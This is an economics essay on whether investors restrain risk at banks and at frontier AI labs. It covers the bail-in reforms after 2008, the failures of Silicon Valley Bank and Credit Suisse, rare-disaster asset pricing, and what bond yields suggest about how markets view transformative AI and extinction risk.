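In a credit boom, banks lend much more than usual and their shares become more likely to crash. Shareholders who understood this would pay less for the shares and so earn more on average. *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) examined 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012 and found that shareholders earned less instead. It estimates that bank shares underperformed safe assets by 37.3 percent over the three years after the largest 5 percent of booms. The losses were especially large when the shares were already expensive relative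 to their dividends.

This is the clearest evidence that shareholders didn't see the risk. The hope of a rescue could explain why they accepted a small reward for bearing it, but hardly why they accepted an average loss. A taste for gambling doesn't explain it well either. People buy lottery tickets that lose money on average because they have a slim chance of winning a fortune, whereas bank shares in a boom offer a modest gain and a chance of collapse. The estimate rests on a fairly small number of very large booms, and it covers whole banking sectors, so it can't show whether investors recognized the riskier banks within a country.

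Other research suggests that shareholders wanted more risk than managers did. Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, compared roughly 250 banks in more than 40 countries and found that banks took more risk when shareholders had more power relative to managers, as measured by the size of the owners' stakes. Their explanation is that an owner with a large stake has both a reason to push managers toward risk and the votes to do it. They also found that the same regulation could be associated with more risk at one bank and less at another, depending on the bank's ownership.

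A powerful owner in this study resembles the founder in the previous section, whose wealth is mostly in one company and who should therefore be careful. But the banks' large owners seem to have pushed for more risk, and the result held when Laeven and Levine accounted for how concentrated the owner's wealth was. The risks weren't necessarily excessive, since a manager who fears for his job may be too cautious even from society's point of view, and a strong owner may only be correcting that.

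If shareholders wanted risk, banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to theirs should have taken more of it and lost more in the crisis. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) tested this on American banks. It found no evidence that these banks did better in the crisis and some evidence that they did worse, in both share returns and return on equity. Larger cash bonuses and more stock options were not associated with worse results.

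Bank chief executives didn't sell their shares before or during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they had hedged them. They lost huge sums as a result. Executives who knew a crash was coming would probably have sold or hedged, so this suggests that even insiders missed the danger.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view, that pay gave executives a reason to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives' large losses in the crisis don't rule this out. Suppose an executive receives $10 million of shares every year for five years and sells them all, while keeping an older holding worth $40 million. If the bank then fails, she loses the $40 million but keeps the $50 million from her sales, some of which she might never have received if the bank had been careful. Settling the question would require adding up everything executives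 took out in the good years.

Phil Angelides, who chaired the official American inquiry into the crisis, called the failure of corporate governance a central issue. Beltratti and Stulz quote his remark in *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis* in order to test it. They compared the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008, without trying to explain why the crisis happened (*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, 2012). The full study, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse than others and hadn't been less risky beforehand. Banks with more capital and more deposit funding did better, while those that relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets proved fragile.

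Stulz (2012) sees no reason in theory why a well-governed bank should take less risk, since good governance means serving shareholders. He found that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to default in 2006. But he also argues that much of the crisis came as a surprise. Banks in countries that restricted their activities did better, although they hadn't been less risky in advance. The rules happened to keep them out of businesses that later did unexpectedly badly. On this view, shareholders lost money on risks that had seemed reasonable, rather than on recklessness they had asked for.

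Surprise can reasonably explain a single crisis, but it fits less well with what Baron and Xiong found over nine decades, because good and bad luck should roughly balance over that long a period. Most plausibly, shareholders wanted the ordinary risks, which had paid well for years, and didn't see how those risks could all go wrong together. They could have paid managers to take those risks without wanting a catastrophe.

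Investors may even have rewarded banks for taking risks. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) studied publicly traded American bank holding companies using data from 2007 and 2013, and found that the market rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest. This could be because investors liked risk or because they expected a rescue, which would raise the value of a risky bank's shares as well as its bonds.

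### From banks to AI labs

The evidence on owners applies best to frontier labs because it depends least on features specific to banks. Strong owners and chief executives whose interests were aligned with shareholders' didn't make banks safer, so there is little reason to think that large stakes held by founders or strategic partners will by themselves make a lab safer. The evidence on peers also applies, because investors judge labs against one another, and if all the labs speed up together, none will look unusually reckless.

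The comparison is weaker for lenders. Banks get much of their money from government-insured depositors, who have no reason to care whether the bank is sound. Labs have no insured depositors, so everyone who funds them could lose money. No lab has a legal guarantee of a rescue either, although a government that depended on a lab's models might hesitate to let it close. Investors in labs may therefore have more reason to watch for ordinary business failure than investors in large banks had.

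A bank's bondholders can ignore risk if the state will cover their losses, and the state can try to change that by refusing to rescue the bank. But refusing to rescue an AI lab wouldn't make its investors pay for the harm a catastrophe does to outsiders.

Banks also publish far better information about their risks than AI labs, which have no agreed quarterly measure of how close they are to causing a catastrophe. The Federal Reserve collects detailed accounts from bank holding companies every quarter, including figures on loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, and examiners inspect the banks. Shareholders benefit from this oversight. Bisetti (2023) found that when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut its remote monitoring of small banks, the value of their shares relative to book value fell by 7 percent. Shareholders had to spend more on their own monitoring, and managers took more for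 themselves.

In *Public Disclosure and Risk-adjusted Performance at Bank Holding Companies*, Hirtle found that banks that disclosed more went on to earn better returns for the risk they took, especially banks that did a lot of trading. But this didn't hold during the financial crisis. Disclosure that helps investors judge everyday risks may not help them much in judging the risk of the rare events that matter most.

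Bank investors also had a long record of failures to learn from, and the shareholders Baron and Xiong studied still neglected the danger of a crash. Investors in frontier labs have no such record, because no lab has caused a catastrophe. Researchers also have less data on labs than on banks. Flannery and Sorescu could compare 83 banking organizations over nine years in which the government's policy changed. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and the one that investors can price on its own, Anthropic, did not list until November 2026.

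## Did the reforms after 2008 make investors restrain banks?

After the crisis, governments tried to end the rescues that large banks' bondholders had counted on. New rules, endorsed by G20 leaders, required a failing bank's own investors to bear its losses in a set order before the state paid anything. Governments wanted bondholders to have a reason to monitor risk again.

### Who loses first

Shareholders bear a bank's losses first. Under the international rules known as Basel III, their money must equal at least 4.5 percent of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and the largest banks need a higher percentage. Requiring more shareholder money restrains risk directly, because it leaves owners less to gain from a gamble.

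Banks never have to repay contingent convertible bonds, which regulators call Additional Tier 1 or AT1, and can skip the interest. If the bank's capital ratio falls below a level set in the contract, usually 5.125 or 7 percent, or regulators decide that the bank is close to failing, the bonds either turn into shares or are written off, depending on the contract. Conversion leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the bank, which gives them a reason to avoid trouble. A write-off gives them less reason to avoid it, because they benefit when a debt that ranked ahead of their shares is canceled.

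Bail-in debt takes losses after that. Regulators can write these bonds down or turn them into shares when the bank fails, while depositors and everyday creditors keep their money. The largest global banks typically need capital and bail-in debt together worth 16 to 20 percent of their risk-weighted assets.

A bank might have 10 of shareholders' money, 2 of AT1 bonds and 8 of bail-in debt for every 100 of risk-weighted assets. A loss of 13 would wipe out the shareholders and AT1 holders and cost the bail-in bondholders 1. Regulators would turn the bondholders' other 7 into shares, and the bank would open on Monday with 7 of capital and its former bondholders as owners.

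Resolution plans set out how regulators would impose losses on a failing bank's investors over a weekend without interrupting payments or access to deposits. Investors have less reason to restrain a bank if they know the government has no orderly way to impose losses and will probably bail the bank out.

### What bond prices showed

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) uses a model to estimate how likely investors thought a rescue was at six of the largest American banks, based on each bank's accounts and the prices of its debt, shares and share options. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), prices before the crisis implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank fail. That rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20 percent. The estimated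 chance of a rescue was still about 87 percent on average, yet the banks' large-scale borrowing cost roughly 170 percent more than before at the same risk of insolvency.

Both can be true. If lenders' estimate of the chance of a rescue falls from 95 to 87 percent, their share of the expected losses rises from 5 to 13 percent, or 2.6 times as much.

The chance of a rescue is much less certain than the proportional rise in lenders' share of losses. Duffie (2020), in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, reported from an earlier draft that the chance had fallen from 65 percent to about 20 percent. Those figures raise the lenders' share of losses from 35 to 80 percent, a 2.3-fold increase that is close to the published result. But a bank whose lenders expect a rescue one time in five is in a very different position from one whose lenders expect it almost nine times in ten, and the data seem unable to settle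 which estimate is right.

Borrowing could also have become more expensive because banks' finances had weakened. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, separates the two explanations by looking at default risk as well as spreads. If banks had only become weaker, both should have risen. If lenders had stopped expecting a rescue, banks would have borrowed less and become less likely to default. After 2010 spreads stayed high while the default risk implied by share options fell back to its earlier level. Large American banks' spreads rose by 34 basis points. In the model, lower odds of a rescue added 28, weaker finances added 18 and tighter capital rules subtracted 12.

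Bail-in bonds allow a more direct test, because a bank may have two very similar bonds, only one of which is exposed to bail-in. *Believing in bail-in?* (Lewrick, Serena and Turner, 2019) matched 100 bail-in bonds with ordinary senior bonds from the same banking group, in the same currency and with nearly the same maturity. Between March 2016 and the start of 2019, the bail-in bonds paid about 20 basis points more on average. The premium was higher at banks with lower ratings, and at banks with less capital and junior debt to take losses first. So investors were charging for risk, as the reformers had hoped.

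But the premium on bail-in bonds shrank when credit markets were strong, and it shrank most for riskier banks. When conditions were good enough, investors charged riskier banks no more than safer ones. Banks responded by selling more bail-in bonds when the premium was low, which was not the response regulators wanted.

It is harder to establish whether the premium made managers more careful. Lewrick and colleagues estimated the extra cost for an average British bank in their sample at about $102 million a year, which seems enough to matter, but they thought it was too early to judge the effect on risk-taking. Duffie attributes the end of rapid growth at the largest American banks to the loss of cheap, rescue-backed borrowing. In Falasconi's model, lower odds of a rescue explain about half of the rise in the extra return banks demanded for holding risky assets, and tighter regulation explains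 most of the rest. These are the best signs of influence, but regulators were raising capital requirements in the same years, and only a model can separate the effect of lower rescue odds from that of tighter regulation.

In its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, found that the price of insuring large banks' debt had become more sensitive to their risk. Large banks' advantage in borrowing costs had fallen since 2012, but not clearly below its pre-crisis level. This looks less favorable than the estimate by Berndt and colleagues, perhaps because of the pre-crisis baseline. The FSB warned that prices before 2007 didn't fully reflect risk.

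The Financial Stability Board (FSB) concluded in the final version of its evaluation in 2021 that the reforms had reduced both excessive risk-taking and danger to the financial system. It acknowledged that its evidence was indirect because few banks had gone through the new procedures for failing banks. In a response to the draft, *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) maintained that too-big-to-fail was "still with us". In 2023, several banks failed within weeks of each other.

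### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups and the venture funds behind them, failed on March 10, 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its 2022 year-end accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. The rules let the bank leave those losses out of its regulatory capital, so its main capital ratio looked healthy.

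Shareholders had noticed some trouble, and the bank's shares had lost nearly two-thirds of their value between late 2021 and March 8, 2023. But much of that fall could have come from the slump in technology, the bank's main market, and the price on March 8 was still higher than at the start of 2023. The share price is therefore hard to read as a warning of imminent failure.

Depositors had far more at stake, since more than 90% of the bank's deposits by value were above the $250,000 limit on government insurance. Deposits had shrunk during 2022, but largely because start-ups were spending their cash. The run began only after the bank announced on March 8 that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after.

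This delay was probably rational. A depositor can leave at any time and get every dollar back, as long as the bank still has cash. Studying a bank's bond losses takes work and only lets a depositor leave a little earlier than everyone else. The bank also did not have much bail-in debt to absorb losses, because the American requirement covered only the largest global banks.

On March 12, 2023, the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also just failed. Shareholders and the parent companies' bondholders got no such protection, which made the threat of loss more believable to them. Large depositors learned that the government might save them even at a bank few people had thought too big to fail.

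But depositors didn't learn to rely on a rescue. The guarantee covered only the two failed banks, and customers withdrew about $100 billion from another lender, First Republic, in the first quarter of 2023, before it failed on May 1. An uncertain rescue may be the worst arrangement, because it gives depositors less reason to choose a bank carefully but still leaves them a reason to run.

### Credit Suisse

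Credit Suisse was one of 30 banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system, and the first of them to fail under the new rules. *The credibility of bail-in* (Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh, 2026) traces the collapse through years of scandals and rating cuts. In October 2022, customers were reportedly withdrawing 12 to 15 billion francs a day. On March 15, 2023, the chairman of its largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, publicly ruled out putting in more money. A 50 billion franc credit line from the Swiss central bank didn't stop the withdrawals, and by March 19 the regulator, FINMA, had declared the bank no longer viable.

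The bank was running out of cash but still met its capital requirements. It therefore never reached the capital trigger in its AT1 bonds, and regulators had to use their own judgment.

FINMA had a resolution plan ready to sign that would have wiped out shareholders and AT1 holders and turned the bail-in bonds into shares. Investors seem to have expected this. In the last days, spreads reached about 25 percentage points on the AT1 bonds and 21 on the bail-in bonds, compared with 8 on ordinary senior debt.

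The Swiss government instead arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS, because it thought it "highly questionable" that a bail-in would restore confidence by Monday morning. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS bore the first 5 billion. UBS raised its offer from 1 to 3 billion francs as the proposed guarantee grew from 5 to 9 billion.

That money went to shareholders. AT1 holders lost everything, about 16 billion francs, although they were supposed to rank ahead of shareholders. Bail-in bondholders lost nothing, and the spread on their bonds dropped from 21 points to between 7 and 8. Regulators in the European Union and Britain quickly announced that under their rules shareholders would take losses first.

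Swiss courts are still deciding whether the AT1 loss was lawful. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court cancelled FINMA's order. Clancy and Wilkes (2025) write in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* that the ruling could cost UBS billions or nothing. The ruling was only partial, and the case was still pending a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

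Other courts have since mostly sided with the state. In July 2026 an appeals court in New York rejected a suit by Credit Suisse bondholders against Switzerland (Frank 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue when it dismissed a claim for state compensation (Feller and Frey 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*). In October it ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled senior managers' bonuses, overturning the same lower court that had ruled for the bondholders. The bonus ruling doesn't decide the bond case, because the bonds have their own contracts, but Bilanz welcomed it as support for the government's handling of the crisis.

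Separately, shareholders were still disputing as of August 2026 whether UBS had paid them too little. Bilanz's *Wie das CS-Debakel juristisch bewertet wird* (2026) describes that question as hard to answer for a bank that was about to shut down. More than three years after the sale, neither group knows for certain what it lost.

### What bondholders learned from the rescue

Di Stefano and colleagues examined 2,036 bonds from 94 European banks in the year before and the year after the sale, leaving out Credit Suisse's own. They wanted to know whether investors still believed that regulators would impose losses on bail-in debt. Call the chance of a crisis p, the chance that AT1 holders then lose α, and the chance that regulators go on to make bail-in bondholders lose β. Then, roughly,

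AT1 spread ∝ p × α

bail-in spread ∝ p × α × β

Dividing the second line by the first leaves β, so the percentage change in β is approximately the percentage change in bail-in spreads minus the percentage change in AT1 spreads, whatever happened to p and α. The table compares spreads 6 to 12 months after the sale with the year before it.

| | AT1 spreads | Bail-in spreads | Implied change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
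| Switzerland | +11% | −6% | about −16% |
| Eurozone | −5% | −13% | about −8% |
| United Kingdom | −5% | −14% | about −9% |

Investors in all three places came to think a bail-in less likely. Di Stefano and colleagues doubt that this was only because investors expected healthy banks to buy failing ones without state help. They note that UBS needed a public guarantee and that small banks, which are easier to buy, didn't benefit more than large ones. Bail-in spreads fell by about 52 basis points more for lower-rated banks than for higher-rated ones.

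The rescue may explain only part of that last result. Lewrick and colleagues had already found that weaker banks' premiums shrink most when markets recover, and markets recovered after the spring of 2023.

Bondholders also seemed to pay less attention to individual banks. Di Stefano and colleagues measured how far yields moved on the day of each earnings announcement. A year or more after the sale, those moves were nearly a third smaller for bail-in bonds and nearly half smaller for senior bonds. The comparison doesn't adjust for how surprising the announcements were, so a run of uneventful earnings could produce the same pattern. Together, the results still make it likely that the sale undid some of the investor discipline that a decade of rules had built.

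### When discipline got stronger, and when it arrived

The reforms had the clearest effect where investors believed they could lose money. The European Union's bail-in law spared bonds that matured before 2016. *Debt holder monitoring and implicit guarantees* (Cutura, 2018) compares exposed and protected bonds at 53 banks and finds that investors demanded 10 to 15 basis points more for the exposed ones. In the sample of Lewrick and colleagues, the premium was about 30 basis points at European banks and only 2 at Japanese ones, whose ratings assumed that the government would step in early. Europe had also shown that it could impose losses when regulators wiped out the junior bondholders of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and sold the bank to Santander for one euro.

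Investors also need a figure they can compare across banks. The premium that Cutura measured came mainly from banks with low capital ratios, which every bank reports. Silicon Valley Bank published its bond losses, but its headline capital ratio left them out, and most people with money there overlooked them.

Investors who hold tradable claims can express doubts about a bank early without damaging it, because selling a bond lowers its price but takes no cash from the bank. A depositor who leaves does take cash out, which gives others reason to follow. Deposits therefore tend to put no pressure on a bank for years and then far too much within days.

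Bonds have a milder form of the same problem. A higher spread doesn't raise a bank's costs until it borrows again, and banks can borrow ahead while investors are relaxed. Credit Suisse's bondholders did eventually charge heavily for risk, but only when all that was left to decide was who would bear the loss.

Frontier labs publish no comparable figure for catastrophic risk, and most have no traded shares of their own. A lab that depends on frequent fundraising could also face sudden discipline, with backers funding it freely until they all stop at once.

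## Can markets price a disaster that has never happened?

Investors in frontier labs have no past AI catastrophe to learn from, but economists have a theory of how people price disasters they have rarely or never seen. The theory explains a good deal about share returns. But it fails for a disaster that would leave no one alive to collect a payout, which is the outcome some people fear most from AI.

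### Rare disasters and share returns

Since the late nineteenth century, shares in the large rich economies have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt. Investors demand this extra return, called a risk premium, for holding something risky. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, calculated that the ordinary ups and downs of consumer spending would justify a premium of only 0.16 points.

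In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that investors were also worried about rare collapses such as the Great Depression. Most economists doubted this, mainly because they thought the disasters he assumed were too large and too frequent. To check, Barro searched the twentieth-century records of 35 countries for falls of at least 15 percent in output per person. He found 60, and 47 of those were linked to the two world wars or the Great Depression. Over 3,500 country-years, that is a probability of about 1.7 percent a year for each country. The average fall was 29 percent and the largest 64 percent.

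Disasters matter so much because shares pay least when people need money most. If every disaster were the same size, Barro's formula would come down to roughly

risk premium ≈ p × (1 − q) × b × [(1 − b)^−γ − 1]

where p is the yearly probability of a disaster and b is the fraction of their consumption that people lose. The number γ measures risk aversion, and (1 − b)^−γ is how much more an extra dollar is worth to someone who has lost that fraction. The chance that the government also defaults, usually through inflation, is q. When that happens, its debt does no better than shares. With Barro's values of 1.7 percent for p, 0.4 for q and 4 for γ, the formula gives these premiums:

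| Consumption lost in each disaster | Value of an extra dollar, compared with normal times | Risk premium (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.9 times | 0.1 |
| 29% | 3.9 times | 0.9 |
| 50% | 16 times | 7.7 |
| 64% | 60 times | 38 |

With the actual mix of disasters, the predicted equity premium is 3.6 percentage points, or 5.4 for companies with a typical amount of debt, and most of that comes from the few worst cases. The result depends heavily on risk aversion, γ: lowering it from 4 to 3 cuts the 5.4-point premium to 2.4. Barro and Ursua (2011) later found in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* that a reasonable level of risk aversion still fits the average premium when the data cover more countries.

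By this reasoning, even a small chance of an AI catastrophe should affect share returns. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption would add almost half a percentage point to the premium on all shares, whereas the same chance of one lab collapsing would add almost nothing.

A constant probability of disaster can't explain why share prices swing as much as they do, so later versions of the theory let the risk vary. Gabaix (2012) varied how badly investors expect each asset to do in a disaster, and Wachter (2013) varied the probability. In both, share prices fall when the risk increases. In Barro's version they rise, because people save more and bid up the price of assets. Raising the probability from 1.7 to 2.5 percent raises share prices from about 20 to 37 times earnings. So economists who agree that investors price disasters can still disagree about whether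 a greater risk of disaster should lower share prices.

### Reading the odds from options

Option prices seem to offer a more direct measure. A put option pays its holder the amount by which a price ends up below a fixed level. Suppose a share index stands at 100, a put at 60 costs 0.50 and a put at 59 costs 0.46. Buying the first and selling the second costs 0.04 and pays 1 if the index ends below 59, so the prices imply a probability of about 4 percent that it will.

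Investors probably think the true odds are lower than the price implies, because they will pay extra for a dollar that arrives in a crash. If such a dollar is worth four times as much to them as an ordinary one, they believe the chance is about 1 percent. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, notes that researchers have used option prices to argue that Barro overstated the chance of an extreme disaster in the United States. But that argument assumes someone will honor the contracts. Finer points out that a nuclear war might have destroyed New York and Chicago, the centers of American finance, so option prices may reveal little about how much investors feared such a war.

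Another approach is to fit a curve to ordinary shocks and extend it to extreme ones. Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* quotes one such estimate, in which a loss of at least 15 percent has a 1.7 percent chance each year, or 57 percent over 50 years. That agrees with Barro's count, but the curve is a poor guide to shocks worse than those people have seen. On the same curve, the chance of losing half or more is roughly one in 12 million a year, yet 8 of Barro's 35 countries lost more than half their output per person around the Second World War. American investors may reasonably expect a lower risk than Greece or the Philippines faced, but hardly that much lower.

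### When everything ends at once

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of 1 next year, dividends grow by 4 percent a year, and investors discount future money at 7 percent a year. The share is worth

1 / (0.07 − 0.04) = 33

Now add a 1 percent chance each year that everything ends, including the company and its shareholders. Investors treat this like an extra percentage point of discounting, so the share is worth

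1 / (0.07 + 0.01 − 0.04) = 25

The danger lowers the value of every company with the same prospects by a quarter, from 33 to 25, whether or not it builds AI, so the drop doesn't penalize the lab in particular. A fund manager who sells the lab's shares has nowhere safer to put the money.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove a general version of this. Investors can't benefit from money if humanity is extinct, so a chance of extinction lowers the price of every payment due in a given year by the same proportion. Dividing one of these prices by another cancels that proportion, leaving a ratio that depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives.

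Extinction risk cancels out of relative prices only for payments due at the same time. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction takes 1 percent off a one-year bond and about 26 percent off a bond that pays once, in 30 years. If the company's dividends grow by 5 percent instead of 4, its shares drop by a third, from 50 to 33, instead of by a quarter. AI companies expect most of their profits far in the future, so their shares might fall more than average on news of such a risk. But a fast-growing drug company's shares would fall just as much, so the drop doesn't penalize the lab for causing the danger.

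The lab that creates the 1 percent danger may even outperform the market. Suppose taking the risk lets it grow by 5 percent a year instead of 4. Its shares are then still worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.05), or 33, while all the others drop to 25. An event study, which measures how far a share price moved beyond what the market explains, would show the lab beating the market by a third.

Insurance against extinction would be useless because no one would be left to pay or collect. A trader who fears extinction can bet that long-term bonds will fall, but the bet pays only if other people come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. This weakens the incentive to correct prices, which is usually what keeps them accurate.

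Investors can price a catastrophe that leaves courts, companies and exchanges working, because some assets do better than others. Shares lost about 15 percent a year after inflation in the Great Depression, by Barro's figures, while short-term government debt gained 7.5 percent. An engineered pandemic would probably hurt airlines and help vaccine makers, and shares in a lab that courts held responsible would fall further than the rest of the market. For this kind of disaster, insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined event happens. Hedges can still fail in such a disaster. In the Second World War, government debt lost 18 percent a year, more than shares did.

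The theory therefore predicts that the risk of a near-total catastrophe will affect prices enormously, but that the risk of extinction will leave the relative prices of comparable assets unchanged. When γ is 4, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much as usual to someone who has lost 90 percent of their consumption, but it is worth nothing after extinction.

### What interest rates might reveal

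If extinction risk lowers the price of all future payments, it should at least show up in the general level of interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea. In the standard textbook rule,

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. With impatience at 1 percent, growth at 2 percent and γ at 1, the rate is 3 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4. If AI instead brought growth of 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31. People who expect to be rich or dead see little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more.

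Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a gauge because the prospect of either faster growth or extinction would raise rates. The prospect of extinction would lower share prices, but growth could move them either way, because it raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89, the researchers found that long-term real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth.

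In the 2023 online essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. Their test relies on the prospect of transformative AI raising rates, but the prospect of a disaster that people survive lowers them. In Barro's model, fearful investors move into safe government debt, and each extra percentage point of disaster probability lowers its return by about 5.3 points.

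| What investors come to think more likely | Safe interest rates | Do some assets gain on comparable ones? |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster that most people survive | Fall | Yes |
| Extinction | Rise | No |
| Very fast growth | Usually rise | Yes |
| Growth that could go very well or badly | Can fall | Yes |

Suppose investors decide that each year AI adds a 0.5 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of a survivable disaster. Interest rates would hardly move, even though investors had become much more worried. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that investors see no danger.

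Economists also dispute the link between interest rates and growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms, and that if it brings new goods, such as an expensive treatment for aging, people might save more to afford them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that people would race to own capital before AI takes over their work, which would push rates up. Maresca finds in a second paper, according to the financial news site Blockworks, that the safe rate could drop almost to zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use AI investment to infer expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, but the risk in their model is so large that the safe rate rises by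 only about half a percentage point.

### Bond yields around AI releases

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bond yields, the returns investors get at current prices, around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

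In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), calls these "doom" and "bliss" and shows that they affect asset prices identically. So even if the yields reflect changing beliefs about extreme outcomes, they can't show whether investors had extinction or abundance in mind.

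The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added up the first version's estimates and found that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have cut the yearly chance investors gave to doom or bliss by 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 3 percent a year, or about one in four over a decade. It is hard to believe that bond traders thought the chance was that high at the start of 2023.

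Björkegren also compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases, rose by about as much around the open ones, and hardly changed overall. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so it would be odd if closed releases made doom or bliss seem less likely and open releases made them seem more likely. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations for falling yields. For instance, the gains from AI may go to wealthy households, which save more, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

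The general rise in interest rates since 2020 does little to support Chow and colleagues. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, put the rise in the long-run real rate at about one percentage point. But their estimates of that rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points over the three-day windows around AI news, so the releases don't explain the increase. A 2026 Reuters column suggested that long-term bond markets might at last be adjusting to AI spending plans, but such plans would raise rates whether or not anyone was thinking about catastrophe.

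### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 investors had good reason to fear a disaster that had never happened. On the evening of October 22, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba and that he would risk nuclear war to have them removed. Finer found that American shares fell 2.63 percent the next day. They had fallen 6.95 percent on one day that May, without any threat of war. Over the 13 days of the crisis the Dow Jones lost 1.2 percent, according to Fortune (2022), and it gained 10 percent in the rest of the year.

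Investors distinguished between companies. Finer compared firms based in the ten largest cities, which both the public and government planners expected the Soviet Union to hit first, with firms elsewhere. Shares of the big-city firms fell 0.73 percentage points more, and the gap narrowed as the crisis eased. Shares of weapons makers did well, while those of luxury sellers did badly. According to a Time report from the period, gold reached its highest price of the year in London, and speculators bid up sugar, copper and wheat.

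Investors could make such distinctions because they expected the economy to survive. Finer cites a 1963 survey in which most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, so a factory in a small town might still be worth owning. The crisis is good evidence that investors can price an unprecedented disaster of that kind, but it can't show whether they would price extinction.

Investors may still have underpriced the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. From surveys and the history of earlier crises, Finer estimated that investors would have put the chance of a nuclear crisis ending in war at about 9 percent. A 9 percent chance of a war that halved share values would lower prices by 4.5 percent even if investors didn't mind risk, although prices probably reflected some of the danger before Kennedy spoke. To match the small fall in share prices, Finer's model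 needs a risk aversion of 2 if war halved survivors' consumption and 1.4 if it cut consumption by 90 percent. Rare-disaster models usually need 3 to 6 to explain ordinary share returns. Finer concludes that investors underreacted, disliked risk less than economists assume, or held beliefs that the surveys don't capture.

Investors have also failed to foresee disasters that did happen. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) note in *Armageddon and the Stock Market* that in 1940, when France and Poland faced extinction as independent states, their share indexes were down less than 25 percent from their peaks. They doubt that share prices can fully reflect something as final as nuclear war. Some investors may also have seen no point in selling, since the money would be no use to them in a nuclear war.

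### Neglect or a small probability?

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012) offer a theory of why investors might ignore a danger altogether. In their model, people consider the outcomes that come to mind easily and leave out unlikely bad ones. Financial firms then sell them securities that seem safe only because of that omission. When news reminds investors of the missing outcome, they rush to sell.

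The simplest reply is that investors have considered an AI catastrophe and think it very unlikely. With a yearly extinction chance of 0.1 percent, the share in the earlier example is worth 32 instead of 33, a difference no one could detect in ordinary price swings. Even alarming beliefs about the risk needn't move the price much. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. If a 10 percent danger were spread evenly over ten years and then passed, the share would be worth about 30.5, or around 8 percent less. A share can fall that much in an ordinary bad month.

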